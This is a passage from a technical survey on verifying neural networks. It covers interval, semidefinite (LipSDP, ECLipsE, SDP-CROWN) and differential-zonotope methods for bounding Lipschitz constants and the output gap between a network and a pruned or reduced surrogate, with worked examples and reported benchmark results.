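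They compared several training methods on a four-layer network that classifies small color photos. Each pixel could change by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels. "Provably robust" is the share of images for which a verifier proved that no such change would cause a mistake:

| Training method | Accuracy | Tightness | Provably robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for bad inputs, no boxes (PGD) | 81.2% | 0.001 | – |
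| Certified training without boxes (COLT) | 78.4% | 0.009 | 60.7% |
| Boxes as a mild penalty (IBP-R) | 78.2% | 0.033 | 62.0% |
| Boxes for a small part of the region (SABR) | 75.6% | 0.182 | 57.7% |
| Boxes for the whole region (IBP) | 63.0% | 0.803 | 51.3% |

With PGD training, the boxes were about 1,000 times too wide after only four layers. Training on boxes for the whole region made them nearly exact but lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. For changes of up to 8 brightness levels, tightness reached 0.977 and accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 69.3% for PGD.

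Tight boxes don't seem to be necessary for provable robustness. Training with the mild penalty gave the highest share of provably robust images even though the boxes were still about 30 times too wide, because the verifier used a more precise method than boxes. The COLT and IBP-R accuracies come from earlier papers, so small differences may not mean much. When Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on boxes, the share of training images they could certify rose up to 7 layers, then fell. Making the networks wider kept helping, though by less and less.

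Training only the surrogate for tight boxes has the same limit as training it for a small product bound, because its layers have to stay close to the original ones. If an original layer rotates a square of radius 1 by 45 degrees, the smallest box around the result has radius 1.41. Any sound box for a surrogate layer within 0.01 of it in every coordinate must have radius at least 1.40, so the next layer starts from a box almost as wide as the original layer's.

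## Semidefinite bounds that treat layers together

Products of norms pass only a single number from one layer to the next, and interval boxes pass only a list of ranges. A joint bound covers the changes in several layers at once, so it can use the constraints between them. The main tool is the semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem in which a matrix of unknowns must have no negative eigenvalues. Standard software reliably finds the best solution as long as the matrix isn't too large.

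Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues introduced LipSDP in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). LipSDP is a semidefinite program that gives an upper bound on a network's global Lipschitz constant in the Euclidean norm. This bound can replace the product of norms in the telescoping bound.

### From slopes to a matrix condition

When two inputs pass through a network, let $\Delta v$ be the difference between the values entering one neuron's activation function, and $\Delta y$ the difference between the values leaving it. For the usual activations, the ratio $\Delta y/\Delta v$ always lies in a fixed interval $[\alpha,\beta]$, which is $[0,1]$ for ReLU. Fazlyab and colleagues also use $[0,1]$ for the sigmoid, but Luo and colleagues prove that the sigmoid's slope never exceeds $1/4$, so a narrower interval works.

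A number $s$ between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ satisfies $(s-\alpha)(s-\beta) \le 0$. Multiplying by $(\Delta v)^2$ turns this into a quadratic inequality on the changes:

$$(\Delta y - \alpha\,\Delta v)(\Delta y - \beta\,\Delta v) \le 0.$$

For ReLU it becomes $\Delta y\,(\Delta v - \Delta y) \ge 0$, which means that the output never moves in the opposite direction to the input and never moves farther than the input does. The product bound uses only the second fact.

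Now take a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1x + b_1) + b_2$. The biases cancel when we subtract one run from the other, so $\Delta v = W_1\Delta x$ and $\Delta f = W_2\Delta y$. Choose a multiplier $t_i \ge 0$ for each hidden neuron and suppose that

$$\rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2 - \|W_2\Delta y\|^2 \;\ge\; 2\sum_i t_i\,\Delta y_i(\Delta v_i - \Delta y_i)$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$, including combinations that the network can't produce. For the combinations it can produce, the right side is never negative, so $\|\Delta f\| \le \sqrt{\rho}\,\|\Delta x\|$. The Lipschitz constant is therefore at most $\sqrt\rho$.

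Both sides are quadratic, so the condition is really about a matrix. If $T$ is the diagonal matrix of the multipliers, the condition for a general slope interval is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -2\alpha\beta\, W_1^\top T W_1 - \rho I & (\alpha+\beta)\,W_1^\top T \\ (\alpha+\beta)\,T W_1 & W_2^\top W_2 - 2T \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0,$$

where $\preceq 0$ means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalues. Every entry depends linearly on $\rho$ and $T$, so finding the smallest possible $\rho$ is a semidefinite program.

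A deeper network has a set of multipliers for each hidden layer, all of which go into one large matrix. Each inequality involves only two neighboring layers, so the matrix is zero outside the blocks on and next to its diagonal. The resulting bound is never worse than the product bound. Setting every multiplier in layer $k$ to the squared product of the later layers' norms satisfies the condition with $\sqrt\rho$ equal to the product bound, and the program can only improve on that choice.

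For the stack of 12 alternating diagonal layers, LipSDP gives the true Lipschitz constant of 1, whereas the product bound is $10^{12}$.

### A worked example

Consider

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x),$$

which equals $x$ for positive $x$ and 0 for negative $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The weights are $W_1 = (2,1)^\top$ and $W_2 = (1,-1)$, with norms $\sqrt5$ and $\sqrt2$. The product bound is therefore $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$. Rescaling the two neurons as well as possible lowers it to 3.

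LipSDP gives 2, with multipliers 1 and 2. For $\rho = 4$ the matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -4 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & -1 & -1 \\ 2 & -1 & -3 \end{pmatrix},$$

and it has no positive eigenvalues. One can also check this by hand. Write $u$ and $v$ for the changes in the two neurons' outputs. Then

$$4(\Delta x)^2 - (u-v)^2 = 2u(2\Delta x - u) + 4v(\Delta x - v) + (2\Delta x - u - v)^2 + 2v^2.$$

The slope inequalities make the first two terms on the right nonnegative, and the other two are squares, so $|u - v| \le 2|\Delta x|$.

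The slope of $f$ is $2s_1 - s_2$, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the slopes of the two ReLUs. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ can each be anything from $-1$ to 1, the slope of $f$ can reach 3, but if they are limited to the range from 0 to 1, it lies between $-1$ and 2. Kuang and colleagues use networks of this form, with general weights in place of 2 and 1, to explain the advantage of semidefinite methods.

### What a method that ignores biases can't rule out

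The network $\mathrm{ReLU}(2x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ has the same weights but a different bias. Between 0 and 1 only its first neuron is active, so its slope there is 2, and a sound bound for it can't be below 2. LipSDP's matrix doesn't include the biases, so LipSDP gives the same bound for both networks. A bound of 2 is therefore the best that any method ignoring biases can give for these weights.

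The same argument works at any depth. With suitable biases, any pattern of active and inactive neurons occurs near some input, so a sound method that ignores biases must allow for every pattern. In one of these patterns, every neuron is active and the network computes $W_L \cdots W_1 x$ plus a constant, so the method's bound is at least $\|W_L \cdots W_1\|$.

Fazlyab and colleagues use a method that ignores biases, and this norm is a lower limit on the bounds such methods can produce. It isn't always a lower limit on the network's own Lipschitz constant, though they treat it as one. For the network with one dead neuron, the norm is a million and the true constant is 0. On digit classifiers with five hidden layers, their bounds came close to the norm, so other methods that ignore biases couldn't have done much better there.

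In the random networks that Dirksen and colleagues studied, only the inactive neurons keep the true constant small. A bound that ignores biases must hold even if every neuron is active, so it must grow by the typical stretch of each matrix, a factor of about 1.4 per layer. Over 100 layers it grows to about $10^{15}$, compared with $10^{45}$ for the product bound. A semidefinite bound can therefore be far smaller than the product bound and still grow exponentially with depth when the true constant hardly grows.

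### A correction to the first version

The 2019 paper also proposed a stronger program, LipSDP-Network, which is unsound. It has a multiplier for each pair of neurons as well as one for each neuron. All the neurons share the same activation function, so the paper also applies the slope inequality to the difference between two neurons. The inequality holds for the values of two neurons at a single network input, but the proof applies it to their changes between two network inputs, where it can fail. Suppose the inputs of two ReLU neurons both rise by 1, one from 0 to 1 and the other from $-2$ to $-1$. The inequality would require both outputs to change by the same amount, but the first rises by 1 and the second stays at 0.

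The resulting bound can be far too small. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, a pair multiplier of $1/2$ satisfies the matrix condition for every positive $\rho$, so the program would certify a Lipschitz constant of 0, even though the function has slope 1 between 0 and 1.

ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, state the theorem with a diagonal $T$, and note that this avoids counterexamples that Pauli and colleagues had reported. The original paper already included the diagonal version under the name LipSDP-Neuron, and that version is sound. However, Fazlyab and colleagues also reported that the pair multipliers gave nearly exact bounds. That result isn't evidence of accuracy, because the faulty program can produce numbers below the true constant.

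### What tightness costs

Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, as Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) note in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*. According to ul Abdeen and colleagues, this is true even for shallow ReLU networks. Unless P equals NP, no method can be both exact and fast on all networks. Kuang and colleagues list several exact methods, such as branch and bound, which take exponential time.

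LipSDP runs in polynomial time, but its running time still rises steeply with network size. On a network with one hidden layer, Fazlyab and colleagues needed 5 seconds for 500 neurons and about 12 minutes for 3,000. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests with 60 neurons per layer, going from 10 layers to 25 raised the time from 28 to 417 seconds. That 15-fold increase is about what cubic growth would give, so it doesn't support their description of the running time as exponential in depth.

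There are several ways to reduce the cost:

- **Fewer multipliers.** LipSDP-Layer uses a single multiplier for all the neurons in a layer. In the worked example this raises the bound only from 2 to 2.08. For two of the alternating diagonal layers, though, it gives about 50 where LipSDP-Neuron gives 1. Kuang and colleagues point out that rescaling neurons doesn't affect LipSDP-Neuron but does affect LipSDP-Layer.
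- **Splitting the network.** One can solve a separate program for every few layers and multiply the results. Fazlyab and colleagues bounded a network with 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons in about 12 minutes by cutting it into five-layer pieces. But multiplying the pieces brings back the product bound's weakness at every cut.
- **Using the zeros in the matrix.** Xue and colleagues replace the one large matrix condition with an equivalent collection of smaller ones. This saves time, especially in deep networks, and doesn't change the bound.

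### Solving one layer at a time

ECLipsE, a 2024 method by Xu and Sivaranjani, uses the block structure to work through the network in order. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, extend it to more activation functions and to limited input regions. The matrix condition for the whole network is equivalent to a chain of smaller conditions. For ReLU they follow the recursion

$$M_k = \Lambda_k - \tfrac14\,\Lambda_k W_k M_{k-1}^{-1} W_k^\top \Lambda_k, \qquad M_0 = I,$$

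where the diagonal matrix $\Lambda_k$ holds the multipliers of layer $k$, up to a common scale.

These matrices have a geometric meaning. If the network's input changes by $\Delta x$, the change $\Delta_k$ in the state after layer $k$ satisfies $\Delta_k^\top M_k \Delta_k \le \|\Delta x\|^2$, which describes an ellipsoid. In the worked example it is the ellipse

$$\tfrac14(u-v)^2 + \tfrac12 v^2 \le (\Delta x)^2,$$

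from which $|u-v| \le 2|\Delta x|$ follows immediately. An ellipsoid can tilt, so it records which changes go together, and a rotation doesn't enlarge it as it would an upright box.

The multipliers determine the ellipsoid's shape. ECLipsE chooses them by solving a small semidefinite program for each layer, which makes the ellipsoid short in the directions that the next matrix stretches most. A choice that suits the next layer may be worse for later ones, so the bound can be looser than the one from LipSDP, which chooses all the multipliers together. A faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast, uses one multiplier per layer and calculates it from a formula.

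Xu and Sivaranjani compared these methods on random networks with 5 inputs and 2 outputs, whose layer norms lay between 0.8 and 2.5. Each cell gives the Lipschitz bound and the time it took:

| Layers × neurons per layer | Product bound | LipSDP-Neuron | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 60 | 2.57 | 0.45 (4 s) | 0.54 (6 s) | 0.92 (0.01 s) |
| 25 × 10 | 564,727 | 26 (2 s) | 239 (18 s) | 2,235 (0.003 s) |
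| 25 × 60 | 106,596 | 7.9 (417 s) | 34 (44 s) | 270 (0.05 s) |
| 70 × 100 | $9.5 \times 10^{14}$ | 37,483 (862 s)* | 96,936 (521 s) | $3.3 \times 10^7$ (0.4 s) |

*Split into pieces of 10 layers, with three running in parallel.

Treating the layers together improves the bound by a factor of about 6 at 5 layers and by more than 13,000 at 25 layers of the same width. ECLipsE-Fast takes a fraction of a second and is still far tighter than the product bound in the deeper networks, so there is little reason to use the product bound there. In a narrow network like the second one, LipSDP is faster and tighter than ECLipsE.

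The experiments also show that splitting a network into pieces can make the bound much looser. GLipSDP, another semidefinite method, gave the same bounds as LipSDP-Neuron on all 20 of the smaller networks. On a network with 70 layers of 60 neurons, it could still treat all the layers together and gave a bound of 201, while LipSDP applied to 10-layer pieces gave 1,760. GLipSDP took about three times as long, and for wider networks it almost always ran past the one-hour limit.

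### Bounds for a small region

ECLipsE-Gen-Local brings the biases back in by restricting the inputs to a ball. It runs the network on the center of the ball, which gives each neuron a central value that depends on the biases. The ellipsoid from the previous layer limits how far the neuron's input can move from that value. If the resulting interval doesn't contain 0, a ReLU has a known slope throughout the ball, either 0 or 1. Narrower slope intervals never make the optimal semidefinite bound worse. When all the slopes in a layer are known, the layer is linear, and the method can multiply its matrix into the next one.

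Xu and Sivaranjani tested this on random networks with 128 neurons per layer. They used leaky ReLU, which has a slope of 0.01 for negative inputs:

| Radius of the ball | 5 layers | 30 layers | 60 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| any (product bound) | 67 | $3.1 \times 10^{10}$ | $4.3 \times 10^{21}$ |
| 1 | 9.2 | 938,200 | $1.4 \times 10^{14}$ |
| 1/5 | 1.6 | 84,710 | $9.3 \times 10^{11}$ |
| 1/25 | 0.95 | 0.0090 | 0.000029 |
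| 1/3125 | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 0.0000063 |
| Slope at the center | 0.235 | 0.0015 | 0.0000063 |

For the smallest ball, the bound equals the slope at the center to the printed precision, so it can't be any tighter. The sudden drop between $1/5$ and $1/25$ probably happens because the ellipsoids shrink once the slopes of enough early neurons are known, and the smaller ellipsoids then determine the slopes of more neurons in the following layers.

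The rows for larger balls matter most for a surrogate guarantee. At radius 1, the 60-layer bound is still $10^{14}$. Many small balls could cover a larger region, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates.

A local bound isn't always tighter than a global one either, because this solver also chooses its multipliers one layer at a time. For a ReLU network with 15 layers of 10 neurons, the local method gave a bound of 35 for inputs in a ball of radius 1, while LipSDP gave 8.3 for all inputs. Both bounds are valid on the ball, so one can use the smaller.

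#### SDP-CROWN

*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bounds the network's outputs over a ball of inputs instead of bounding a Lipschitz constant. It builds on linear bound propagation, a family of fast verifiers that find a linear function of the input that lies below the output everywhere in the region. These verifiers treat the neurons separately and work best on boxes. To handle a ball of radius $r$ in $n$ dimensions, they enclose it in a box whose corners are $\sqrt n\,r$ from the center.

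SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the linear function but uses a semidefinite argument to recompute its constant term for the ball itself. This adds one parameter per layer, whereas a full semidefinite method adds about $n^2$. Chiu and colleagues prove that the recomputed term can improve the bound by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$.

A sum of ReLUs shows where the gain comes from. Suppose we want an upper bound on $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \cdots + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_{100})$ over a ball of radius 1 around the origin. The true maximum is 10, reached when every coordinate is 0.1. If we bound each ReLU separately, we know only that its input lies between $-1$ and 1, and the best line above ReLU on that interval is $x/2 + 1/2$. The 100 constants add up to 50, and the linear part can reach 5 on the ball, so the bound is 55. With the same slopes, the formula of Chiu and colleagues lowers the constant from 50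 to 5, and the bound becomes 10, the true maximum.

The SDP-CROWN paper also tests its method on a nine-layer network that classifies small color photos. The network has about 65,000 neurons, which is too large for a full semidefinite method. The test measures the percentage of images for which a verifier can prove that no change within a certain Euclidean distance would alter the answer. Three verifiers based on bound propagation with boxes proved this for 2.5% to 6% of images, taking up to 289 seconds per image. SDP-CROWN proved it for 63.5%, taking 73 seconds per image. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants proved it for 47.5% and took almost no time.

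### How much this helps on trained networks

Most of the large improvements above come from deep random networks. On the trained three-layer digit classifier whose neurons Kuang and colleagues rescaled, the semidefinite method ECLipsE lowered the product bound from 26.78 to 17.88 in 4 minutes 46 seconds. Rescaling alone lowered it to 21.94, more than half of that reduction, in 31 seconds. They report that the difference between semidefinite and rescaled bounds almost disappears in some other cases, such as when the network is trained with an adaptive optimizer. They expected LipSDP to take several times longer than ECLipsE on the digit classifier but give no figure for it.

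The classifier is shallow, though, and in the random networks most of the benefit appears with depth. So it is hard to tell from these experiments whether deep trained networks benefit as much as deep random ones.

Xu and Sivaranjani's local method gave more modest improvements on trained networks too. For a digit classifier with three hidden layers, the bound was about 79 on balls of radius $1/2$ and mostly between 15 and 21 on balls of radius $1/256$. For a second classifier, trained to have small slopes, they calculated how far an image could move with its label guaranteed to stay the same. On average, this distance was 6.14 times as large with the local bounds as with the product bound.

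### Downstream constants for a surrogate

These methods can give a surrogate guarantee when applied to the subnetwork after each layer $k$. The resulting joint bound $\bar D_k$ on the subnetwork's Lipschitz constant replaces $D_k$ in the telescoping bound.

Suppose the random network with 25 layers of 60 neurons follows a layer whose surrogate is off by 0.01. That layer contributes up to 1,066 to the sum under the product bound and 0.08 under LipSDP's bound. For the 12 alternating diagonal layers, the joint constants equal the true ones.

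It isn't necessary to start again for every $k$. For a ReLU network whose last layer is linear, one can go backward from $P_{L-1} = W_L^\top W_L$ with

$$P_{k-1} = W_k^\top T_k\,(2T_k - P_k)^{-1}\,T_k W_k,$$

where the multipliers in $T_k$ must be large enough that $2T_k - P_k$ has only positive eigenvalues. A change $\Delta$ in the state after layer $k$ then changes the output by at most $\sqrt{\Delta^\top P_k \Delta}$, so $\bar D_k$ is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $P_k$. A single pass gives all the constants. In the worked example, multipliers 1 and 2 turn $P_1 = W_2^\top W_2$ into $P_0 = 4$, which is the bound of 2 again.

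The matrix $P_k$ also shows which errors can affect the output. Suppose the surrogate of the hidden layer in the worked example always makes both neurons' outputs too large by the same amount, at most 0.1. The layer error is 0.14 and $\bar D_1$ is 1.41, so their product is 0.2. But the two errors cancel in the output, and $\sqrt{\Delta^\top P_1\Delta}$ is 0. If the direction of a layer's error is at least partly known, it is better to bound this quantity directly.

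As before, constants from the original network are paired with layer errors measured on the surrogate's states, and vice versa. Local constants also need the region premise, which here means that the ball must be a region of states at layer $k$ with room for the accumulated error.

These constants apply to errors measured in Euclidean length. If a layer's error is at most 0.01 in each of 100 coordinates, its Euclidean length can be as large as 0.1, so 0.1 is the value that enters the sum.

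LipSDP's argument does not cover transformers. It applies to layers that consist of a matrix and an activation with bounded slope, which excludes dot-product attention. Xu and Sivaranjani leave even residual networks to future work.

#### What remains loose

With global constants, the semidefinite bound still does not depend on the biases. In the earlier network that adds 50 neurons and subtracts 50 others, the bound is 50 even when the neurons cancel completely. In a chain with one neuron per layer, the semidefinite bound is no better than the product bound, so the network with the dead neuron still gets a bound of a million.

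Local constants do use the biases, but they can still reflect states that never occur. The interval for each neuron comes from an ellipsoid that is usually larger than the true set of changes, and the solver treats the slopes of different neurons as independent. The bound may therefore allow for two neurons being active at the same time even if they never are.

The telescoping bound adds another kind of looseness, which would remain even if the downstream constants were exact. Each $\delta_k$ is the worst error over all states in a region and each $D_k$ is the worst stretch over all pairs of states, but these worst cases may come from different inputs. Suppose both layers of the original network return their input unchanged, the first surrogate layer adds 0.01 only to positive numbers, and the second adds 0.01 only to negative ones. Every nonzero input ends up with an error of 0.01, but the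 telescoping bound is 0.02. With $L$ layers, this can make the bound up to $L$ times too large. Avoiding it requires tracking the gap between the two networks for each input, which semidefinite programs can also do.

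## Following the difference between two networks

Enclosing each network's outputs separately and then subtracting the ranges gives a loose bound on their difference, as we saw with the interval boxes. If two identical networks each have outputs between 0 and 10, the bound is 10, although the true difference is 0.

Zonotopes fix part of this problem, because both networks' states can depend on the same input variables. The errors from ReLU remain. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, compare two copies of the network

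$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$$

for inputs between 0 and 1. The second ReLU has a kink inside its input range, so each copy replaces it with a straight line plus an error variable. When we subtract, the lines cancel but the error variables don't, because nothing records that the two errors are always equal. Even with the line that has the smallest error, the difference can be anything from $-0.5$ to 0.5. (Athavale and colleagues use a looser line and get $-1$ to 1.)

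A difference bound instead follows the gap between the two networks' states from layer to layer. In this example the gap starts at 0 and stays there, so the bound is 0.

### Updating the gap

Let $a$ and $\hat a$ be the states of the original and the surrogate before some layer, and let $\Delta = a - \hat a$. If the layers have weights $W$ and $\hat W$ and biases $b$ and $\hat b$, adding and subtracting $W\hat a$ gives

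$$(Wa + b) - (\hat W\hat a + \hat b) = W\Delta + (W - \hat W)\,\hat a + (b - \hat b).$$

The first term is the old gap after passing through the original's weights. The rest is the error this layer adds, measured on the surrogate's state. This is the front-to-back version of the telescoping argument, written as an exact equation before taking norms. *SimCert* uses the back-to-front version, $\hat W\Delta + (W - \hat W)\,a + (b - \hat b)$.

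Because the equation keeps signs and directions, errors from different layers can cancel. The equation also gives the true error in the example at the end of the last section, in which one surrogate layer was wrong only on positive numbers and the next only on negative ones. If we split the inputs at 0 and follow the gap on each half, we get the true error of 0.01 instead of 0.02.

ReLU is harder, because the result depends on whether each neuron is on or off. Let $v$ and $\hat v$ be the inputs to a neuron in the original and to its counterpart in the surrogate, with $\Delta = v - \hat v$. Each input may be always positive, always negative or able to change sign over the region, which makes nine combinations. Some are mirror images of each other:

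| Original's neuron | Surrogate's neuron | Gap after ReLU | New error variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| always positive | always positive | $\Delta$ | no |
| always negative | always negative | 0 | no |
| always positive | always negative | $v$ | no |
| can change sign | always negative | $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ | no |
| can change sign | always positive | $\Delta + \mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$ | yes |
| can change sign | can change sign | between 0 and $\Delta$ | yes |

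The fourth row needs no new variable because the analysis of the original network has already enclosed $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$.

The last row is the most important one when the networks are similar. It follows from the slope inequality that LipSDP uses for two inputs to one network. If $\Delta$ lies between $-d$ and $d$, Teuber and colleagues replace the new gap with $\Delta/2$ plus an error of at most $d/2$. This error shrinks with the gap, however wide the neuron's own range is. For example, if both neurons' inputs range from $-1$ to 1 but never differ by more than 0.01, enclosing the two ReLUs separately allows their outputs to differ by up to 0.505. Following the gap gives the best possible bound, 0.01.

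### From ReluDiff to VeryDiff

Paulsen, Wang and Wang introduced this approach in 2020 with ReluDiff, a tool that bounds the gap above and below by linear functions of the network's input. At a ReLU that can change sign, ReluDiff replaces these functions with constants, which don't capture how the gap depends on the input. Its successor, NeuroDiff, keeps linear functions there, which makes the bounds tighter.

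Teuber and colleagues built VeryDiff, which carries three zonotopes through the layers, one for each network's states and one for the gap. The zonotopes share variables, so the analysis tracks which gaps can occur together with which states. The surrogate's zonotope contains every state the surrogate can reach, so the region premise needs no separate proof. If no coordinate of the final gap can exceed $\varepsilon$, the proof is finished. Otherwise, VeryDiff cuts the input region in half and repeats the analysis on each half.

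They tested it on two kinds of pruned networks:

- Networks for aircraft collision avoidance, known as ACAS, have 5 inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Pruning had removed 5–30% of the neurons, and the outputs had to stay within 0.05 of the original's.
- A classifier of handwritten digits has 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Pruning had removed 5% of the neurons, and the outputs had to stay within 1. Either every pixel could change by 3 to 6 brightness levels, or 15 to 24 chosen pixels could take any value.

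Each tool had two minutes per query. The speedup is how many times faster VeryDiff was, in the median, on queries that both tools solved:

| Tool | ACAS: proved | ACAS: speedup | Digits: proved | Digits: speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | – | 352 | – |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 15 | 175 | 517 |
| Marabou | 110 | 141 | 10 | 184 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 37 | 0 | 13 |

α,β-CROWN and Marabou are general verifiers, which receive the two networks joined into one. The figure of 517 is probably exaggerated, because α,β-CROWN's settings made it spend 80% of its time refining bounds. It was also better at finding counterexamples for the digit classifier, with 110 against VeryDiff's 62. NeuroDiff checks a slightly different property, so it needed its own comparison, in which VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 43 on ACAS and 4.5 on digits. That 4.5 is the only one of the nine median speedups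 for $\varepsilon$-equivalence below 10.

The tools differ in many other ways, so these speedups don't isolate the benefit of following the gap. To measure it, Teuber and colleagues also ran VeryDiff with the gap zonotope switched off, so that it subtracted the other two zonotopes instead. On ACAS this version proved 149 queries instead of 150 and was usually slightly faster. ACAS has only 5 inputs, so VeryDiff can cut the region into pieces so small that few neurons change sign, and subtraction then works well enough. That isn't practical on the digit benchmark, which has 784 inputs, and switching off the gap zonotope there reduced the number of proofs from 352 to 23.

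Following the difference between the two networks still helped after retraining. For digit classifiers that were trained further after 21% or 51% of their weights had been removed, it raised the number of proofs from 106 to 484 out of 3,200 queries. Another 310 queries had counterexamples, and about three quarters of the total remained undecided.

### Proving that the top class agrees

A small gap doesn't help much with proving top-1 equivalence, which requires both networks to choose the same class on every input. If the original's top class leads another class by $m$, and the gap can reduce that lead by at most $c$, then the surrogate's lead is at least $m - c$. But top-1 equivalence also covers inputs on which the original's lead is barely above 0, and on those inputs any positive $c$ could allow the surrogate to choose a different class.

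If the original's lead is known to be large throughout the region, a small gap proves agreement, as in the earlier example with logits of 12 and 9. But the surrogate's own output bounds will probably prove it too, since they are usually about as tight as the original's. In the experiments, following the gap reduced the number of top-1 proofs from 895 to 885 on one set of digit queries and from 1,433 to 1,401 on another, because the extra computation left less time for splitting the input region. Teuber and colleagues argue that the limitation applies to every method based on differences, not just zonotopes.

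Their solution is to require agreement only where the original is confident. Classifiers turn logits $z_i$ into probabilities with the softmax function, $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If class $i$ has probability at least $\delta$, then for every other class $j$

$$z_i - z_j \ge \ln\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

For $\delta = 0.9$ the lead is at least 2.2, so the networks agree if the gap can't reduce the lead by more than that. With two classes, this condition on the lead is equivalent to the one on the probability. With five classes, it also includes some inputs on which the original network's confidence is only 69%, so the proof is harder but still sound.

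They tested this on small networks that classify sprays of particles at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where strict time limits make pruned networks attractive. The networks had 16 inputs and two or four hidden layers of 20 to 80 neurons. The team pruned 10–50% of the neurons and then trained the networks further. The input regions were boxes, some of them several standard deviations wide, far larger than a small neighborhood of one data point. VeryDiff found counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 queries. This is unsurprising for some of the pruned networks, whose accuracy had dropped from about 75% to below 40%.

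Of the remaining 173 queries, VeryDiff proved 77 and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On those that both proved, VeryDiff was faster by a median factor of 324.5. With the gap zonotope switched off, VeryDiff still proved 73, so most of its lead in the number of proofs comes from other parts of the tool. The gap zonotope mattered more for speed, and made individual queries at $\delta = 0.99$ faster by a factor of up to 677. For one lightly pruned network, VeryDiff completed a proof at $\delta = 0.9$ in five minutes with the gap zonotope, while the version without it had covered only 19% of the input region after ten minutes.

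### Why checking equivalence is hard

Deciding either kind of equivalence is coNP-complete, as mentioned earlier, but one might hope that the problem becomes easy when the weights are nearly the same. In the worst case it doesn't. Take any ReLU network $f$ with one output, and compare

$$0.001 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(f(x) + 1)$$

with a surrogate that changes the last weight from 0.001 to 0. The outputs differ by less than 0.001 on a whole region exactly when $f$ is negative on the whole region. A fast method for checking equivalence would therefore also decide whether an arbitrary network is always negative, which is already a coNP-complete problem. The proof by Teuber and colleagues for top-1 equivalence also starts from a question about a single network. They show that the confidence-based property is at least as hard.

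*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) shows that the standard problem, searching for a violation of a linear specification, stays in NP for quantized networks. If the specification can refer to individual bits, the problem can become PSPACE-complete, which probably makes it much harder.

The same paper points out that most verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while actual networks round at every step, and that this mismatch can invalidate a guarantee. The mismatch also affects the results above. Teuber and colleagues note that none of the available equivalence checkers has a proper argument that it is sound in floating-point arithmetic.

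### Bounding the difference with a semidefinite program

Following the difference between two networks layer by layer requires matching each neuron with a counterpart in the other network. *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees* (Drummond, Turner and Duncan, 2021) avoids this by putting every neuron of both networks into one semidefinite program, so the surrogate network can have a different number of layers and neurons.

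Let a neuron in the original have input $v$ and output $p = \mathrm{ReLU}(v)$, and let a neuron in the surrogate have input $w$ and output $q = \mathrm{ReLU}(w)$. Then $p$ and $p - v$ are never negative, and at least one of them is always 0, so $p(p - v) = 0$. The same holds for $q$ and $w$. Multiplying nonnegative quantities from the two networks gives two more conditions:

$$p\,(q - w) \ge 0, \qquad q\,(p - v) \ge 0.$$

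These products connect the networks. Using $p^2 = pv$ and $q^2 = qw$, we can write

$$(p-q)^2 = (p-q)(v-w) - p\,(q-w) - q\,(p-v) \;\le\; (p-q)(v-w).$$

If the neurons receive the same input, the right side is 0 and the outputs must be equal. For different inputs, this is the slope inequality again. All these values come from a single network input, so the mistake in LipSDP-Network doesn't arise here.

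The program combines such conditions, together with the limits on the input, to prove a bound of the form

$$\|f(x) - g(x)\|_2^2 \le \gamma_x\|x\|_2^2 + \gamma$$

for every $x$ in a box. Unlike global LipSDP, it uses the biases.

Drummond and colleagues go further and also optimize the surrogate's weights to make this bound small. The problem then contains products of unknown weights and unknown multipliers, so it is no longer convex. They restrict the choices to recover a semidefinite program, but the restriction can loosen the bound or exclude a better surrogate. A single computation produces both a smaller network and a guarantee on its worst-case error.

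Their examples are tiny. In the first, the original network has one input, one output and 10 hidden neurons with random weights, and the input lies between $-10$ and 10. The bound held for every surrogate size they tried and fell as they allowed more neurons, but they call it conservative. The largest error they observed didn't always fall with the bound and was higher at two neurons than at one, so a surrogate with a smaller bound isn't necessarily better.

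In the second example, they approximated a network with four hidden layers of 4 neurons by one with three layers of 3. The surrogate captured some of the original's variation, whereas pruning 32 of the original's 56 weights left a network with constant output. The comparison gives their method an advantage because they did not retrain the pruned network. Drummond and colleagues list looseness and scaling to large networks among the open problems. The matrix has a row for every neuron in both networks, so applying the method directly to even one MLP block of a language model would involve thousands of rows.

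### Larger networks, rounding and other activations

*SimCert* reports worst-case results from NeuroDiff on a much larger network, a classifier of small color photos with five layers of 2,048 neurons. With 1% of the network pruned and an allowed output difference of 0.015, NeuroDiff could guarantee similarity while each of 30 randomly chosen pixels moved by up to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10% pruned, that limit fell to 0.30, even though the allowed difference was raised to 0.1. NeuroDiff can therefore handle networks with about 10,000 neurons when the input region is small enough, but in these tests 994 of the 1,024 pixels stayed fixed.

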